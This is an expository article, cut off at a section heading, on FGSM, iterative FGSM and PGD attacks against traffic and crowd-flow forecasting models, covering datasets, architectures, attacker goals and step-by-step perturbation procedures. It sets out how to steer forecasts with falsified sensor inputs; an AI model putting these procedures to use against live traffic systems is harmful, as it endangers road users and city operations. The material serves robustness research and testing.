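# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on crowd and traffic flow forecasting models: FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD

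## How cities' flows are forecast, and what an adversarial input is

Traffic and crowd-flow forecasting predicts how many people or vehicles will soon move through each part of a city, or how fast the vehicles will travel, from recent measurements of the same quantities. These forecasts help to route drivers, dispatch taxis and warn of dangerous crowding, and many now come from neural networks. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small change to its input, computed to make the forecast wrong or to move it towards a result the attacker has chosen. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version (i-FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) compute that change from a gradient, which lists how quickly the model's error changes with each input value. Researchers mostly run these attacks on models they have trained themselves, to find out how badly a forecaster can fail on data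 that differ only a little from real data.

### Grids of counts and networks of sensors

The data come in two forms, one of which is counts on a grid. *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction* (Zhang, Zheng and Qi, 2016) divides a city into grid cells and counts movements into and out of each cell. A taxi whose GPS position is outside a cell at one reading and inside it at the next adds one to that cell's inflow, and a taxi that leaves adds one to its outflow. The inflows and outflows of all cells in one time interval make up a crowd-flow state. Public safety was part of the motive for the work, and the paper opens with a New Year's Eve crush in Shanghai that killed 36 people.

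Their Beijing dataset, TaxiBJ, comes from the GPS traces of more than 34,000 taxis in four periods between July 2013 and April 2016. The taxis stand in for crowds of people. The grid has 32 by 32 cells, so one state holds 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 numbers. The dataset has 22,459 usable half-hour intervals.

Most of the evidence on attacks against grid forecasters comes from Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*. In the version of TaxiBJ that they use, a cell is about one kilometre across. They divide every count $n$ by 1,000 and cap the result at 1:

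$$x = \min(n/1000,\ 1)$$

A count of 250 becomes 0.25, while 1,000 and 1,400 both become 1, which makes them indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues had instead scaled the data to the range from −1 to 1, using the smallest and largest counts. The same numerical change to an input can therefore represent different numbers of taxis in the two set-ups.

In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) prepared the two road-sensor datasets that matter most here. METR-LA holds speeds from 207 loop detectors (wire coils under the road surface) on the highways of Los Angeles County, from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY holds speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. Both have one reading per sensor every five minutes. Li and colleagues say PEMS-BAY covers six months but give 31 May as its last day. The end date is probably the mistake, because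 *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) lists 52,116 time steps, or about 181 days.

Since sensors do not sit on a grid, each dataset also needs a graph that links sensors to their neighbours. Li and colleagues set the weight of the link between sensors $i$ and $j$ to

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

if their distance is below a threshold, and to zero otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances. They measure distance along the road, because two detectors on opposite carriageways can be metres apart and register very different speeds.

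### From past readings to a forecast

A forecaster's input is a history window: the current state stacked with the $h$ states before it. In the notation of Ali and colleagues, a model $F$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ maps the window to a forecast of the next state,

$$y^{t+1} = F_\theta(x^{t-h}, \dots, x^{t-1}, x^{t})$$

They tried values of $h$ from 2 to 20. With $h = 5$, the window covers six states, or three hours, and contains 12,288 numbers, any of which an attacker might alter. Every half hour the window moves forward by one state, dropping the oldest and keeping the other five. In their experiments, the error on unaltered data mostly rose slightly with $h$, which they tentatively attributed to underfitting.

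Studies that use road-sensor data usually forecast several time steps at once. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) uses the past 12 readings from each sensor to forecast the next 12, so an hour of data yields a forecast for the following hour. On the PEMS-BAY dataset, the model takes in 3,900 speeds and forecasts another 3,900.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the forecasts close to what happened. The crowd-flow models minimise the average squared error, $(F_\theta(X) - x^{t+1})^2$, where $X$ is the window. Wu and colleagues minimise the average absolute error, $|F_\theta(X) - x|$, over all sensors and future steps. A miss of ten counts a hundred times as much as a miss of one under squared error, but only ten times as much under absolute error. An attacker also has to choose an error to differentiate. Researchers then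 test the trained model on a later stretch of the data, and they perturb that same stretch.

Accuracy on unaltered data is the baseline for measuring an attack's damage. On TaxiBJ, the best model of Zhang and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 16.69 movements per cell and interval, compared with 57.69 for a forecast that averages past counts from the same time of the week. On PEMS-BAY, the model of Wu and colleagues had a mean absolute error of 1.30 for speeds 15 minutes ahead and 1.95 for speeds an hour ahead.

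### Four architectures

The models differ mainly in which past readings can influence which forecasts. This is also what decides how far a false reading spreads.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest of these architectures. It flattens the window into a list of numbers and passes the list through several layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of all values in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, so any input cell can affect any output cell. The design does not encode which cells are neighbours or which states came earlier; the model must learn these relations from the data during training. Ali and colleagues use MLPs with three, five and ten hidden layers. They include this architecture partly because of earlier evidence that adversarial inputs computed against MLPs also work comparatively well against other models.

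ST-ResNet, the model of Zhang and colleagues, treats a state as an image with two channels, inflow and outflow. Its convolutional layers compute each new value from a 3 × 3 patch of cells, so one layer connects only adjacent cells, and each further layer extends the reach by one cell in every direction. Connecting every cell with the whole 32 × 32 grid takes more than 15 layers. Deep stacks are hard to train, so ST-ResNet uses residual units, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The original model has separate branches for the last few intervals, the same time on previous days, and previous weeks. It weights the branches separately for each cell and adds weather and holidays. Ali and colleagues keep only the half-hourly history, so that all their models receive the same input, and use one to three residual units where the original had up to twelve. If they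 kept the original filters and number of layers per unit, no cell in these smaller networks draws on the whole city.

T-GCN, short for temporal graph convolutional network, works on a graph. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2018), in *T-GCN*, first apply a graph convolution, which mixes each node's value with those of its neighbours; two such layers bring in the neighbours' neighbours. A gated recurrent unit then reads the mixed states in order and carries a memory $h_t$ from one step to the next:

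$$h_t = u_t * h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) * c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is new content computed from the current readings and the old memory, and the gate $u_t$, a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, sets how much of the old memory is kept. (This $h_t$ is unrelated to the history length $h$.) Zhao and colleagues tested T-GCN on taxi speeds for 156 roads in Shenzhen and on speeds from 207 detectors in Los Angeles, so Ali and colleagues are wrong to state that the original papers of all three of their architectures used TaxiBJ. On the Beijing grid, the cells have to serve as nodes, and the number of neighbours per cell is an extra setting, which Ali and colleagues vary from 1 to 10.

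Graph WaveNet, the model of Wu and colleagues, learns part of its graph. Training gives every sensor two short lists of numbers, one for its role as a source of influence and one for its role as a receiver. With these lists as the rows of matrices $E_1$ and $E_2$, the learned link weights are

$$\tilde{A} = \mathrm{SoftMax}(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_1 E_2^{\top}))$$

ReLU sets negative products to zero, and SoftMax scales each sensor's weights to sum to one. Two sensors with no short road between them can be strongly linked. Over time, the model uses convolutions that use only past readings and skip some of them. The gaps widen with each layer, so the span of past readings the model covers grows exponentially with depth. The model forecasts all future steps at once, whereas the recurrent model of Li and colleagues feeds each forecast back in to make the next.

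### Small changes with large effects

Zhao and colleagues added Gaussian and Poisson noise to their data, saw the error measures change little, and concluded that T-GCN is robust. That may be fair for random sensor noise, but the test provides almost no evidence about robustness to deliberately designed noise.

An adversarial change to the inputs can shift a forecast much more than random noise of the same size, as a linear forecaster shows. Suppose a forecast is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and all the weights have the same size $a$, some positive and some negative. If every input moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the forecast typically shifts by about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon a$. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every input in the direction that raises the forecast, which shifts it by $n\varepsilon a$, or $\sqrt{n}$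 times as much. With the 12,288 inputs of a six-state window, the factor is about 111. Neural networks are not linear, but Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, cite an argument by Ian Goodfellow and co-authors that roughly linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough for adversarial inputs to exist.

An adversarial input is the original input $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta$, chosen to make some measure of error as large as possible within a limit. Liu, Liu and Jiang give the general form, which for a forecaster with true future values $y$ reads

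$$\max_{\delta}\ L(F_\theta(x + \delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$L$ is the error measure. The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest absolute change to any single value, so the condition means that $-\varepsilon \le \delta_i \le \varepsilon$ for every input value $i$. The perturbation budget is $\varepsilon$, and its size in vehicles depends on how the data were scaled. An attacker who wants a particular forecast instead minimises the distance between the model's output and that forecast, under the same limit. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change all 12,288 values by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. In image recognition, a small $\varepsilon$ is supposed to keep the change invisible to a human viewer. Few people inspect a table of taxi counts that way, so whether altered traffic data would pass for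 real has to be checked separately.

These attacks happen at test time and are also known as evasion attacks. The model has finished training, its parameters stay fixed, and only the data fed to it are false. In a poisoning attack, someone instead corrupts the training data so that the resulting model is faulty. The two can overlap when a model is in operation. Liu, Liu and Jiang note that operators often update forecasting models online, for example every hour, and a false reading could then spoil today's forecast and later end up in the training data.

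An outsider can get nonexistent vehicles into a live system's data without breaking into a server. Zhu and colleagues describe a German artist who pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones, each running Google Maps, along an empty street until the service displayed the street as congested. This was not an adversarial input in the strict sense, because he used no gradients and did not try to keep the change small. Zhu and colleagues also say that it is unclear which model Google uses.

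How well an attacker can choose $\delta$ depends on what he knows. Liu, Liu and Jiang distinguish three cases:

- White-box: the attacker has the model with all its parameters and gradients, the input data and the true future values.
- Grey-box: the attacker has the model and the input data but not the future values.
- Black-box: the attacker sees the input data and can query the model for forecasts, or trains a substitute model and attacks that.

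Nobody knows the future traffic while a forecaster is running, so Liu, Liu and Jiang regard the grey-box case as the main practical one and the white-box case as useful for understanding attacks and training defences. Ali and colleagues use "white-box" differently, for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters. This attacker does not need the true future, because he steers the forecast towards a target he chooses. Readers comparing "white-box" results should check which definition each paper uses.

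### From image recognition to traffic

The attack methods were developed for images before they were used on traffic. Zhu and colleagues credit Christian Szegedy and co-authors with discovering adversarial inputs for deep networks in 2013, in work on image classifiers. Goodfellow and co-authors then introduced FGSM, and the iterative version and PGD had appeared by 2017.

Research on adversarial attacks turned to traffic forecasting in 2021. That April, Zhu and colleagues attacked three graph-based forecasters, including T-GCN, by altering a small set of nodes, and estimated the gradients using only queries to the models. In September, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) reported in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* that perturbations at a single node could spread through a large part of the graph. In 2022, Liu, Liu and Jiang adapted PGD to road sensors,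 with Graph WaveNet as their main target. In 2023, Ali and colleagues ran FGSM, i-FGSM and PGD against grid forecasters, and said they were the first to do so. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tests five graph-based forecasters mainly with a "physics-aware" attack, and uses a 30-step PGD attack, constrained only by the size of the perturbation, for comparison.

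## Setting the attacker's goal: which loss, and which future values

Gradient-based attacks differentiate a number, which in most of them is the distance between the model's forecast and some other set of values. Before computing anything, the tester therefore has to choose which values to measure the distance from and whether the attack should increase or reduce it.

### Away from the truth, or towards a target

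An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible. With squared error and true future values $y$, the general objective given earlier becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|F(x+\delta) - y\|^2$$

A targeted attack pulls the forecast towards a state that the attacker has chosen, such as a jam on an empty road:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|F(x+\delta) - y_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

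The gradient has the same form in both cases. If $r$ is the reference, meaning whichever of $y$ and $y_{\text{target}}$ the attack uses, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta \|F(x+\delta) - r\|^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\big(F(x+\delta) - r\big)$$

where the Jacobian $J$ lists how fast each forecast value changes with each input value. An untargeted attack adds a step along the signs of this gradient, and a targeted attack subtracts it.

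An untargeted attack succeeds if the forecast error is large, and a targeted attack succeeds if the forecast ends up close to the target. Ali and colleagues run only targeted attacks, so a smaller adversarial loss means a more vulnerable model. They write the opposite below their definition of the loss, but correctly treat a falling loss as evidence of vulnerability in their results.

The formula also shows what an attacker gains from knowing the true future. For a single forecast value, $y$ affects the direction of the step only through the sign of $F(x) - y$: if the forecast is already too high, the attack pushes it higher. Suppose the model forecasts 250 taxis, 240 arrive, and the attacker can shift the forecast by 50 either way. Pushing up gives an error of 60 and pushing down gives 40. Without the true value he has to guess, and a wrong guess costs him 20, twice the model's ordinary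 error. Hindsight is therefore worth little when an attack can move the forecast much further than the model usually errs, and a lot when it cannot. (With many forecast values, $y$ also affects how much weight each one gets.)

### How a forecaster differs from a classifier

The attacker's goal is simpler in image classification. A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and an attack succeeds once it moves the input into another region. A natural approach is to look for the smallest perturbation that does this. A well-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to change the label.

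Unlike a classifier, a forecaster has no decision boundary. Its output changes continuously with its input, so almost any perturbation changes the forecast somewhat, and no particular size marks the point where the model fails. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fre-CW* that a very small perturbation may do too little damage and a large one is easy to detect, so the attack has to limit the size directly. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to forecasting by replacing the misclassification penalty with the mean squared distance to a target sequence and clipping the altered input to a fixed range around the original. An evaluator who wants to report a success rate for attacks on a forecaster has to choose an error threshold for success, such as 100 taxis in a cell, and the rate will depend on that threshold.

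A further difficulty is that the attacker has to alter the readings before their label exists, because the label of a history window is the traffic that follows it. In image classification, the image already has a label when the attacker gets it, and he can usually see what it shows.

### Stand-ins for the future

On archived data, the simplest solution is to use the recorded future, as Liu, Liu and Jiang do in their white-box setting. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) likewise defines the attacker's gain as the squared error against the true future. It assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system in order to defend against the worst case, while acknowledging that a real adversary may not have this knowledge. This is a legitimate use, but the result only estimates, in hindsight, how wrong the forecast could have been for a given perturbation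 budget. It does not show that anyone could have caused the error at the time.

The difference matters most for attacks that are supposed to run live. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attack forecasts of electricity use as the readings arrive. Their attacker sees only a recent stretch of data and alters fewer than 10% of the time steps. They score the damage against the true next value, which is fine because scoring happens afterwards, but they do not state which future value they use to compute the gradient. If they use the true value, the attacker needs a reading that does not exist yet, and the attack could not run in real time as described.

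Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, rule out the true future as information leakage. In their first statement of the attack, they replace it with the model's own forecast on the unaltered data. This forecast is available as soon as the window is, and if the model is accurate, it is close to the truth. But it contains a trap. The objective becomes

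$$D(\delta) = \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|^2, \qquad \nabla D(\delta) = 2\,J^{\top}\big(F(x+\delta) - F(x)\big)$$

At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero for every model and every input. Since $D$ is never negative, the attacker starts at the minimum of the function he wants to maximize. FGSM multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so it returns the original input. Iterative FGSM does the same at every step if it starts from $\delta = 0$. A tester who overlooks this could report that the model withstands FGSM perfectly, even though the test never changed the input. Switching to absolute error does not help, because its slope is undefined at zero and common software sets it to 0 there.

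The equivalent shortcut works for classifiers. An attacker without the label can use the model's predicted class instead, because the usual classification loss still has a nonzero gradient there unless the model is completely certain. This may be why the trap is easy to miss when adapting code from image recognition.

A random start solves the problem for iterative attacks. For a small random perturbation $\delta_0$, the forecast changes by about $J\delta_0$, so the gradient is about

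$$2\,J^{\top} J\,\delta_0$$

This is generally not zero, and it favours the input patterns to which the forecast is most sensitive. Near zero, $D$ is almost the same for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so chance determines whether a start drives the forecasts up or down. It makes sense to try several starts and keep the best, but the attacker has to choose it by $D$. If the tester chooses the start with the largest error against the recorded future, the selection reintroduces hindsight.

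Liu, Liu and Jiang move the reference instead of the starting point. Their substitute label is the model's forecast plus uniform noise:

$$\tilde{y} = F(x) + u, \qquad u_i \sim U(-\varepsilon/10,\ \varepsilon/10)$$

At zero perturbation, the difference between forecast and reference is now $-u$, and the gradient is $-2J^{\top}u$, so even a single step has a direction. They say the noise is meant to make the attack directions more diverse, and do not discuss the zero gradient.

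With speeds scaled to the range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise moves each substitute value by at most 0.05. The exact amount hardly matters for the first step, because doubling $u$ leaves the signs of $J^{\top}u$ unchanged. Once the forecast has moved by much more than 0.05, the noise is negligible and the attack in effect pushes the forecast away from the clean one. The initial direction is still random, as it is with a random start. If the noise is independent for each sensor, the first step is meant to raise some forecasts and lower others, and these effects partly cancel on sensors that share inputs.

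Liu, Liu and Jiang use this label in their grey-box attack, the one that could run on a live system. The attacker uses the trained forecaster to estimate even the latest readings from earlier ones. Not knowing the future seems to weaken the attack only a little. On PEMS-BAY, the mean absolute error reached 6.13 without the true values and 6.47 with them, although the researchers retrained the forecaster between the two experiments. Both errors are several times the clean error of about 2, which fits the argument about hindsight above.

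### Goals that need no future values

A targeted attack does not need the missing label, as long as the target does not depend on the future. It also avoids the trap, since the forecast does not start out equal to the target. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, assume the attacker does not know the true future, so they have FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD all aim for a forecast of 0. They attacked TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google Research, on hourly electricity demand in northern Illinois. All three attacks more than doubled the mean absolute error against the true demand, from 0.257 to 0.534 with FGSM, 0.651 with iterative FGSM and 0.665 with PGD.

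The choice of target limits how much damage such a test can reveal. Ma and colleagues report mean squared errors and R² scores (the share of the variance that the forecast explains) which imply that the true values have a variance of about 0.8. They probably standardised the data, in which case the target of 0 means roughly average demand, not a blackout. A forecast that hit this target exactly would then have a mean squared error of about 0.8, and PGD already reached 0.67. A more extreme target might have produced larger errors with the same budget.

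Feng and colleagues chose a target that is much too close to the truth to show damage. It is

$$y_{\text{target}} = y + 0.1\,|y|$$

and $y$ is apparently the recorded future. (If it were the model's own forecast, the distance before any attack would be a tenth of the average forecast, and their reported distances, such as 0.420, are far too large for that on normalised data.) Their attack is therefore targeted but still needs hindsight. It also aims at a forecast that is only 10% wrong. On their weather data, it cut the mean absolute distance to the target from 0.216 to 0.086 for one of the two models. Many of the attacked forecasts may well have been *more* accurate than the originals. The experiment does show that the attacker can steer the forecast, but a low distance to this target is not evidence of harm.

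Liu, Jiang and colleagues also use a target. They prefer a recognisably abnormal forecast to one that merely deviates, so their target is random noise with the mean and standard deviation of the input data. They aim to minimise the distance to this target, but their update, as printed, adds the sign of the estimated gradient of that distance. Taken literally, this step would move the forecast away from the target, so anyone reproducing the attack should check the sign.

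Other targets correspond to something an attacker might want. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) alters the initial conditions of a weather model to move extreme events, such as hurricanes, towards a predefined event. In traffic, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* targets an invented low-speed forecast on selected road links to represent a jam. Its norm-limited comparison attack maximises the error against the true speeds. The two attacks therefore differ in their goal, in what the attacker is assumed to know about the future, and in how they may change the inputs, so a difference in damage cannot be attributed to the input constraints alone.

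Sometimes the attacker cares only about the direction. He may want to make a district look busier, with no particular number in mind. For a set $S$ of cells, he can maximise

$$\sum_{i \in S} F_i(x+\delta)$$

This requires neither a future value nor a target. Its gradient is the sum of the rows of $J$ for those cells, which is generally not zero at the start. Ali and colleagues do much the same in one visual comparison, where they try to raise the predicted inflow as far as possible.

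For traffic, the success of a directional attack is better measured by the signed change from the clean forecast than by which side the forecast ends up on, because the change is zero when the attack does nothing. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which feeds fabricated news articles to forecasting systems built on language models, counts a directional attack as successful if the forecast ends up on the attacker's side, even if it started there. An article with no influence can therefore count as a success.

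A targeted attack can also fail because the model never produces anything like the target. Ali and colleagues tested this by setting $\varepsilon = 1$, which allows any change to inputs between 0 and 1, and running PGD for 500 steps towards each of two target states. The MLP gave nearly the same output for both. T-GCN and ST-ResNet came much closer, but neither reproduced the targets exactly. Ali and colleagues call this limited expressiveness and attribute it to the similarity of the crowd-flow states in TaxiBJ. Suitable inputs may also exist that PGD did not find. Either way, if an attack with a small budget ends far from its target, that is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester also reports how close the attack gets with no effective limit on the perturbation.

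## Computing the perturbation with FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD

All three attacks change each input value by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that value. FGSM takes one step, while iterative FGSM and PGD take many and recompute the gradient after each. In the formulas below, $x$ is a history window with values between 0 and 1, $L(\delta)$ is the squared distance between the forecast for $x+\delta$ and the reference, and $s$ is $+1$ for an untargeted attack and $-1$ for a targeted one.

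### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from their argument that neural networks are too nearly linear: a cheap perturbation that works on a linear model should then also work on a network. One of their image classifiers misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a forecaster, the perturbation is

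$$\delta = s\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(0)\big)$$

On a six-state window of the Beijing taxi data, the computation runs as follows:

1. Scale the counts and stack the six states into one input of 12,288 numbers.
2. Run the model on this input to get the clean forecast.
3. Compute the loss from the forecast and the reference.
4. Backpropagate the loss to the input, with the procedure that training uses to adjust the parameters.
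5. Replace each derivative with its sign: +1, −1 or, if it is exactly zero, 0.
6. Multiply the signs by $s\varepsilon$ and add the result to the input.
7. Raise any value below 0 to 0 and lower any value above 1 to 1.
8. Convert the values to whole vehicles, scale them again and run the model on the result to measure the effect.

One backward pass gives all 12,288 derivatives. Estimating them by changing one input at a time would take more than 12,000 runs of the model.

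Step 7 prevents negative counts. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, or 50 taxis, a cell with 30 taxis can lose only 30. A tester has to check that the software clips to the valid range, because *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes this as an option. The report's printed formula for FGSM also omits the sign function, so anyone who codes it as printed moves each input by $\varepsilon$ times its derivative, which is a different and often much weaker attack.

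### Why the sign is the best direction for a linear model

Suppose that a forecast is linear in its input, $F(x) = w^\top x + c$, and that the attacker wants it as high as possible. A perturbation changes the forecast by

$$w^\top\delta = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term contains one $\delta_i$, and each $\delta_i$ has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. Under $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$, the largest possible value of $w_i\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the attacker gets it with $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The whole sum is then

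$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

No other perturbation within the budget raises the forecast more. The size of a weight doesn't affect the choice, because changing an unimportant input by the full $\varepsilon$ doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. If the budget applied to the total change instead, the attacker would change only the input with the largest weight.

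The result also holds for the squared error of a single forecast value. If the clean forecast misses the true value by $r$, the loss under attack is $(r + w^\top\delta)^2$, and its maximum is $(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2$. An untargeted FGSM attack reaches this maximum if $r$ is not zero and the perturbation does not push any count below 0 or above the cap. With several forecast values, moving an input in one direction can increase some squared errors and decrease others, so FGSM may miss the best combination of moves even in a linear model.

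Researchers disagree about how well this linear explanation describes real networks. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called it generally accepted but proposed another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested it directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count how many linear pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. On image classifiers, a line in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than one in a random direction, and the original and altered images lay on different pieces. The gradient at the starting point therefore becomes outdated faster in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can still do a lot of damage, but this is a good reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

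### How one step can overshoot a target

A targeted attack has a second problem with single steps, and it occurs even if the model is perfectly linear. Take a model that forecasts the inflow of one cell from two input values:

$$F(a, b) = 0.8a - 0.3b + 0.05$$

With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$, the forecast is 0.18, or 180 taxis in the scaling of Ali and colleagues. The attacker wants 0.30. The derivative of the squared distance between the forecast and this target is $2(0.18 - 0.30) \times 0.8 = -0.192$ for $a$ and $+0.072$ for $b$. A targeted attack changes each input in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, so it raises $a$ and lowers $b$.

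With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM sets $a$ to 0.30 and $b$ to 0, and the forecast becomes 0.29. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it sets $a$ to 0.40 and would set $b$ to −0.10, but counts can't be negative, so $b$ is held at zero and the forecast is 0.37. Doubling the budget moves the forecast from 0.01 below the target to 0.07 above it. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the forecast is 0.45, which is further from the target than it was before the attack.

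The gradient is correct everywhere in this model, but its sign gives the direction of the target and not the distance, and FGSM always uses the whole budget. A larger budget cannot make the *best* perturbation worse, because the larger range contains the smaller one. So if the adversarial loss rises with $\varepsilon$, as it did for FGSM on the perceptron of Ali and colleagues, the attack has used its budget poorly, and the model has not become more robust. One remedy that takes little computation is to try several fractions of the step and keep the best. Here, half of the 0.2 step gives 0.29.

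An untargeted attack on a single linear forecast cannot overshoot, since the error has no upper limit to run past.

### Iterative FGSM

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted to know whether adversarial images still fool a classifier that sees them through a phone camera. For this work they introduced the basic iterative method, which is the same as iterative FGSM. Each iteration is a small FGSM step from wherever the last one ended:

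$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_k + s\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\delta_k))\big), \qquad \delta_0 = 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns the altered input to the allowed range. For images, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, writes this operation with a maximum pixel value of 255. For scaled counts the maximum is 1, and a proposed value $z_i$ for an input that was originally $x_i$ becomes

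$$\min\{1,\ x_i + \varepsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x_i - \varepsilon,\ z_i\}\}$$

For a window of flows, the steps are:

1. Start with the original window, and choose the number of iterations $N$ and the step size $\alpha$.
2. Run the model on the current window, and compute the loss and its gradient there.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that its sign gives.
4. Bring any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its *original* value back to the edge of that range.
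5. Bring any value below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.
6. Return to step 2 until $N$ iterations are complete.

It is easy to measure the range in step 4 from the previous iteration by mistake, which lets the perturbation grow to $N$ times the step size.

In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, ten steps of 0.02 give the following sequence:

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
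| 1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.306 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.284 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.306 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.306 |

The attack ends with a forecast of 0.306, while FGSM with the same budget ended at 0.37. After the sixth step the forecast is above the target, so the signs flip and the next step lowers it. The forecast then alternates between 0.306 and 0.284, because steps of 0.02 are too large to bring it any closer to the target. One further step of 0.005 from the last row would give 0.3005.

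Iterative perturbations can be less robust than FGSM perturbations to changes made after the attack. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier survey, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations survived being photographed and iterative ones did not. Traffic readings are not photographed, but an operator may round or smooth them after an attacker has altered them. A tester who expects this should apply the same rounding or smoothing before measuring the attack's effect.

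### PGD, and where papers draw the line

The attack that machine-learning papers call PGD goes back to Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the same update as iterative FGSM. In its usual form it starts from a random point in the allowed range:

1. Draw a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for each input value, add it, and bring the result back to between 0 and 1.
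2. Run the model, and compute the loss and its gradient at the current window.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ according to its sign.
4. Project the result onto the allowed range, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted window.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ iterations.
6. Start again from other random points if time allows, and keep the perturbation with the best loss for the attacker.

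A random start can find perturbations that FGSM and iterative FGSM miss. Suppose that a model forecasts two cells from two inputs. The forecast for the first cell is exactly right and changes by $2(\delta_a - \delta_b)$. The forecast for the second is 0.01 too high and changes by $0.1(\delta_a + \delta_b)$. Each forecast enters the gradient in proportion to its current error, so the first cell contributes nothing to it at the start. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises both inputs and gets a total squared error of 0.0009. Iterative FGSM does no better, because raising both inputs equally keeps the first forecast exactly right. A random start almost always makes $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ unequal, which gives the first cell an error for the attack to amplify. Once PGD has pushed the two inputs to opposite edges, the total squared error is 0.1601. (Real forecasts are rarely exactly right, but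 the gradient underweights any sensitive forecast with a small error in the same way.)

Papers disagree about what distinguishes PGD from iterative FGSM. Ali and colleagues use step size. Their i-FGSM takes $N$ steps of $\varepsilon/N$, while their PGD has a freely chosen $\alpha$, and their formulas include no random start for either. (Both formulas print the clipping limits as "ε, ε"; the lower one should be −ε.) Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, distinguish the attacks by the random start and use the same step size for both. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) draws a similar distinction and credits the iteration itself to Kurakin and colleagues.

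*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives another difference, which is that PGD projects while the basic iterative method clips. When the limit applies to each value separately, the two operations give the same result, because the nearest permitted window is the one in which every excessive value has moved back to its limit. Projection differs from clipping under other kinds of limit, for example if the attacker may alter only a certain number of sensors of their choice.

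Readers can therefore tell little from an attack's name about what a study ran. They need the starting point, $\alpha$, $N$ and the number of restarts to reproduce or compare the attack.

### Choosing the step size

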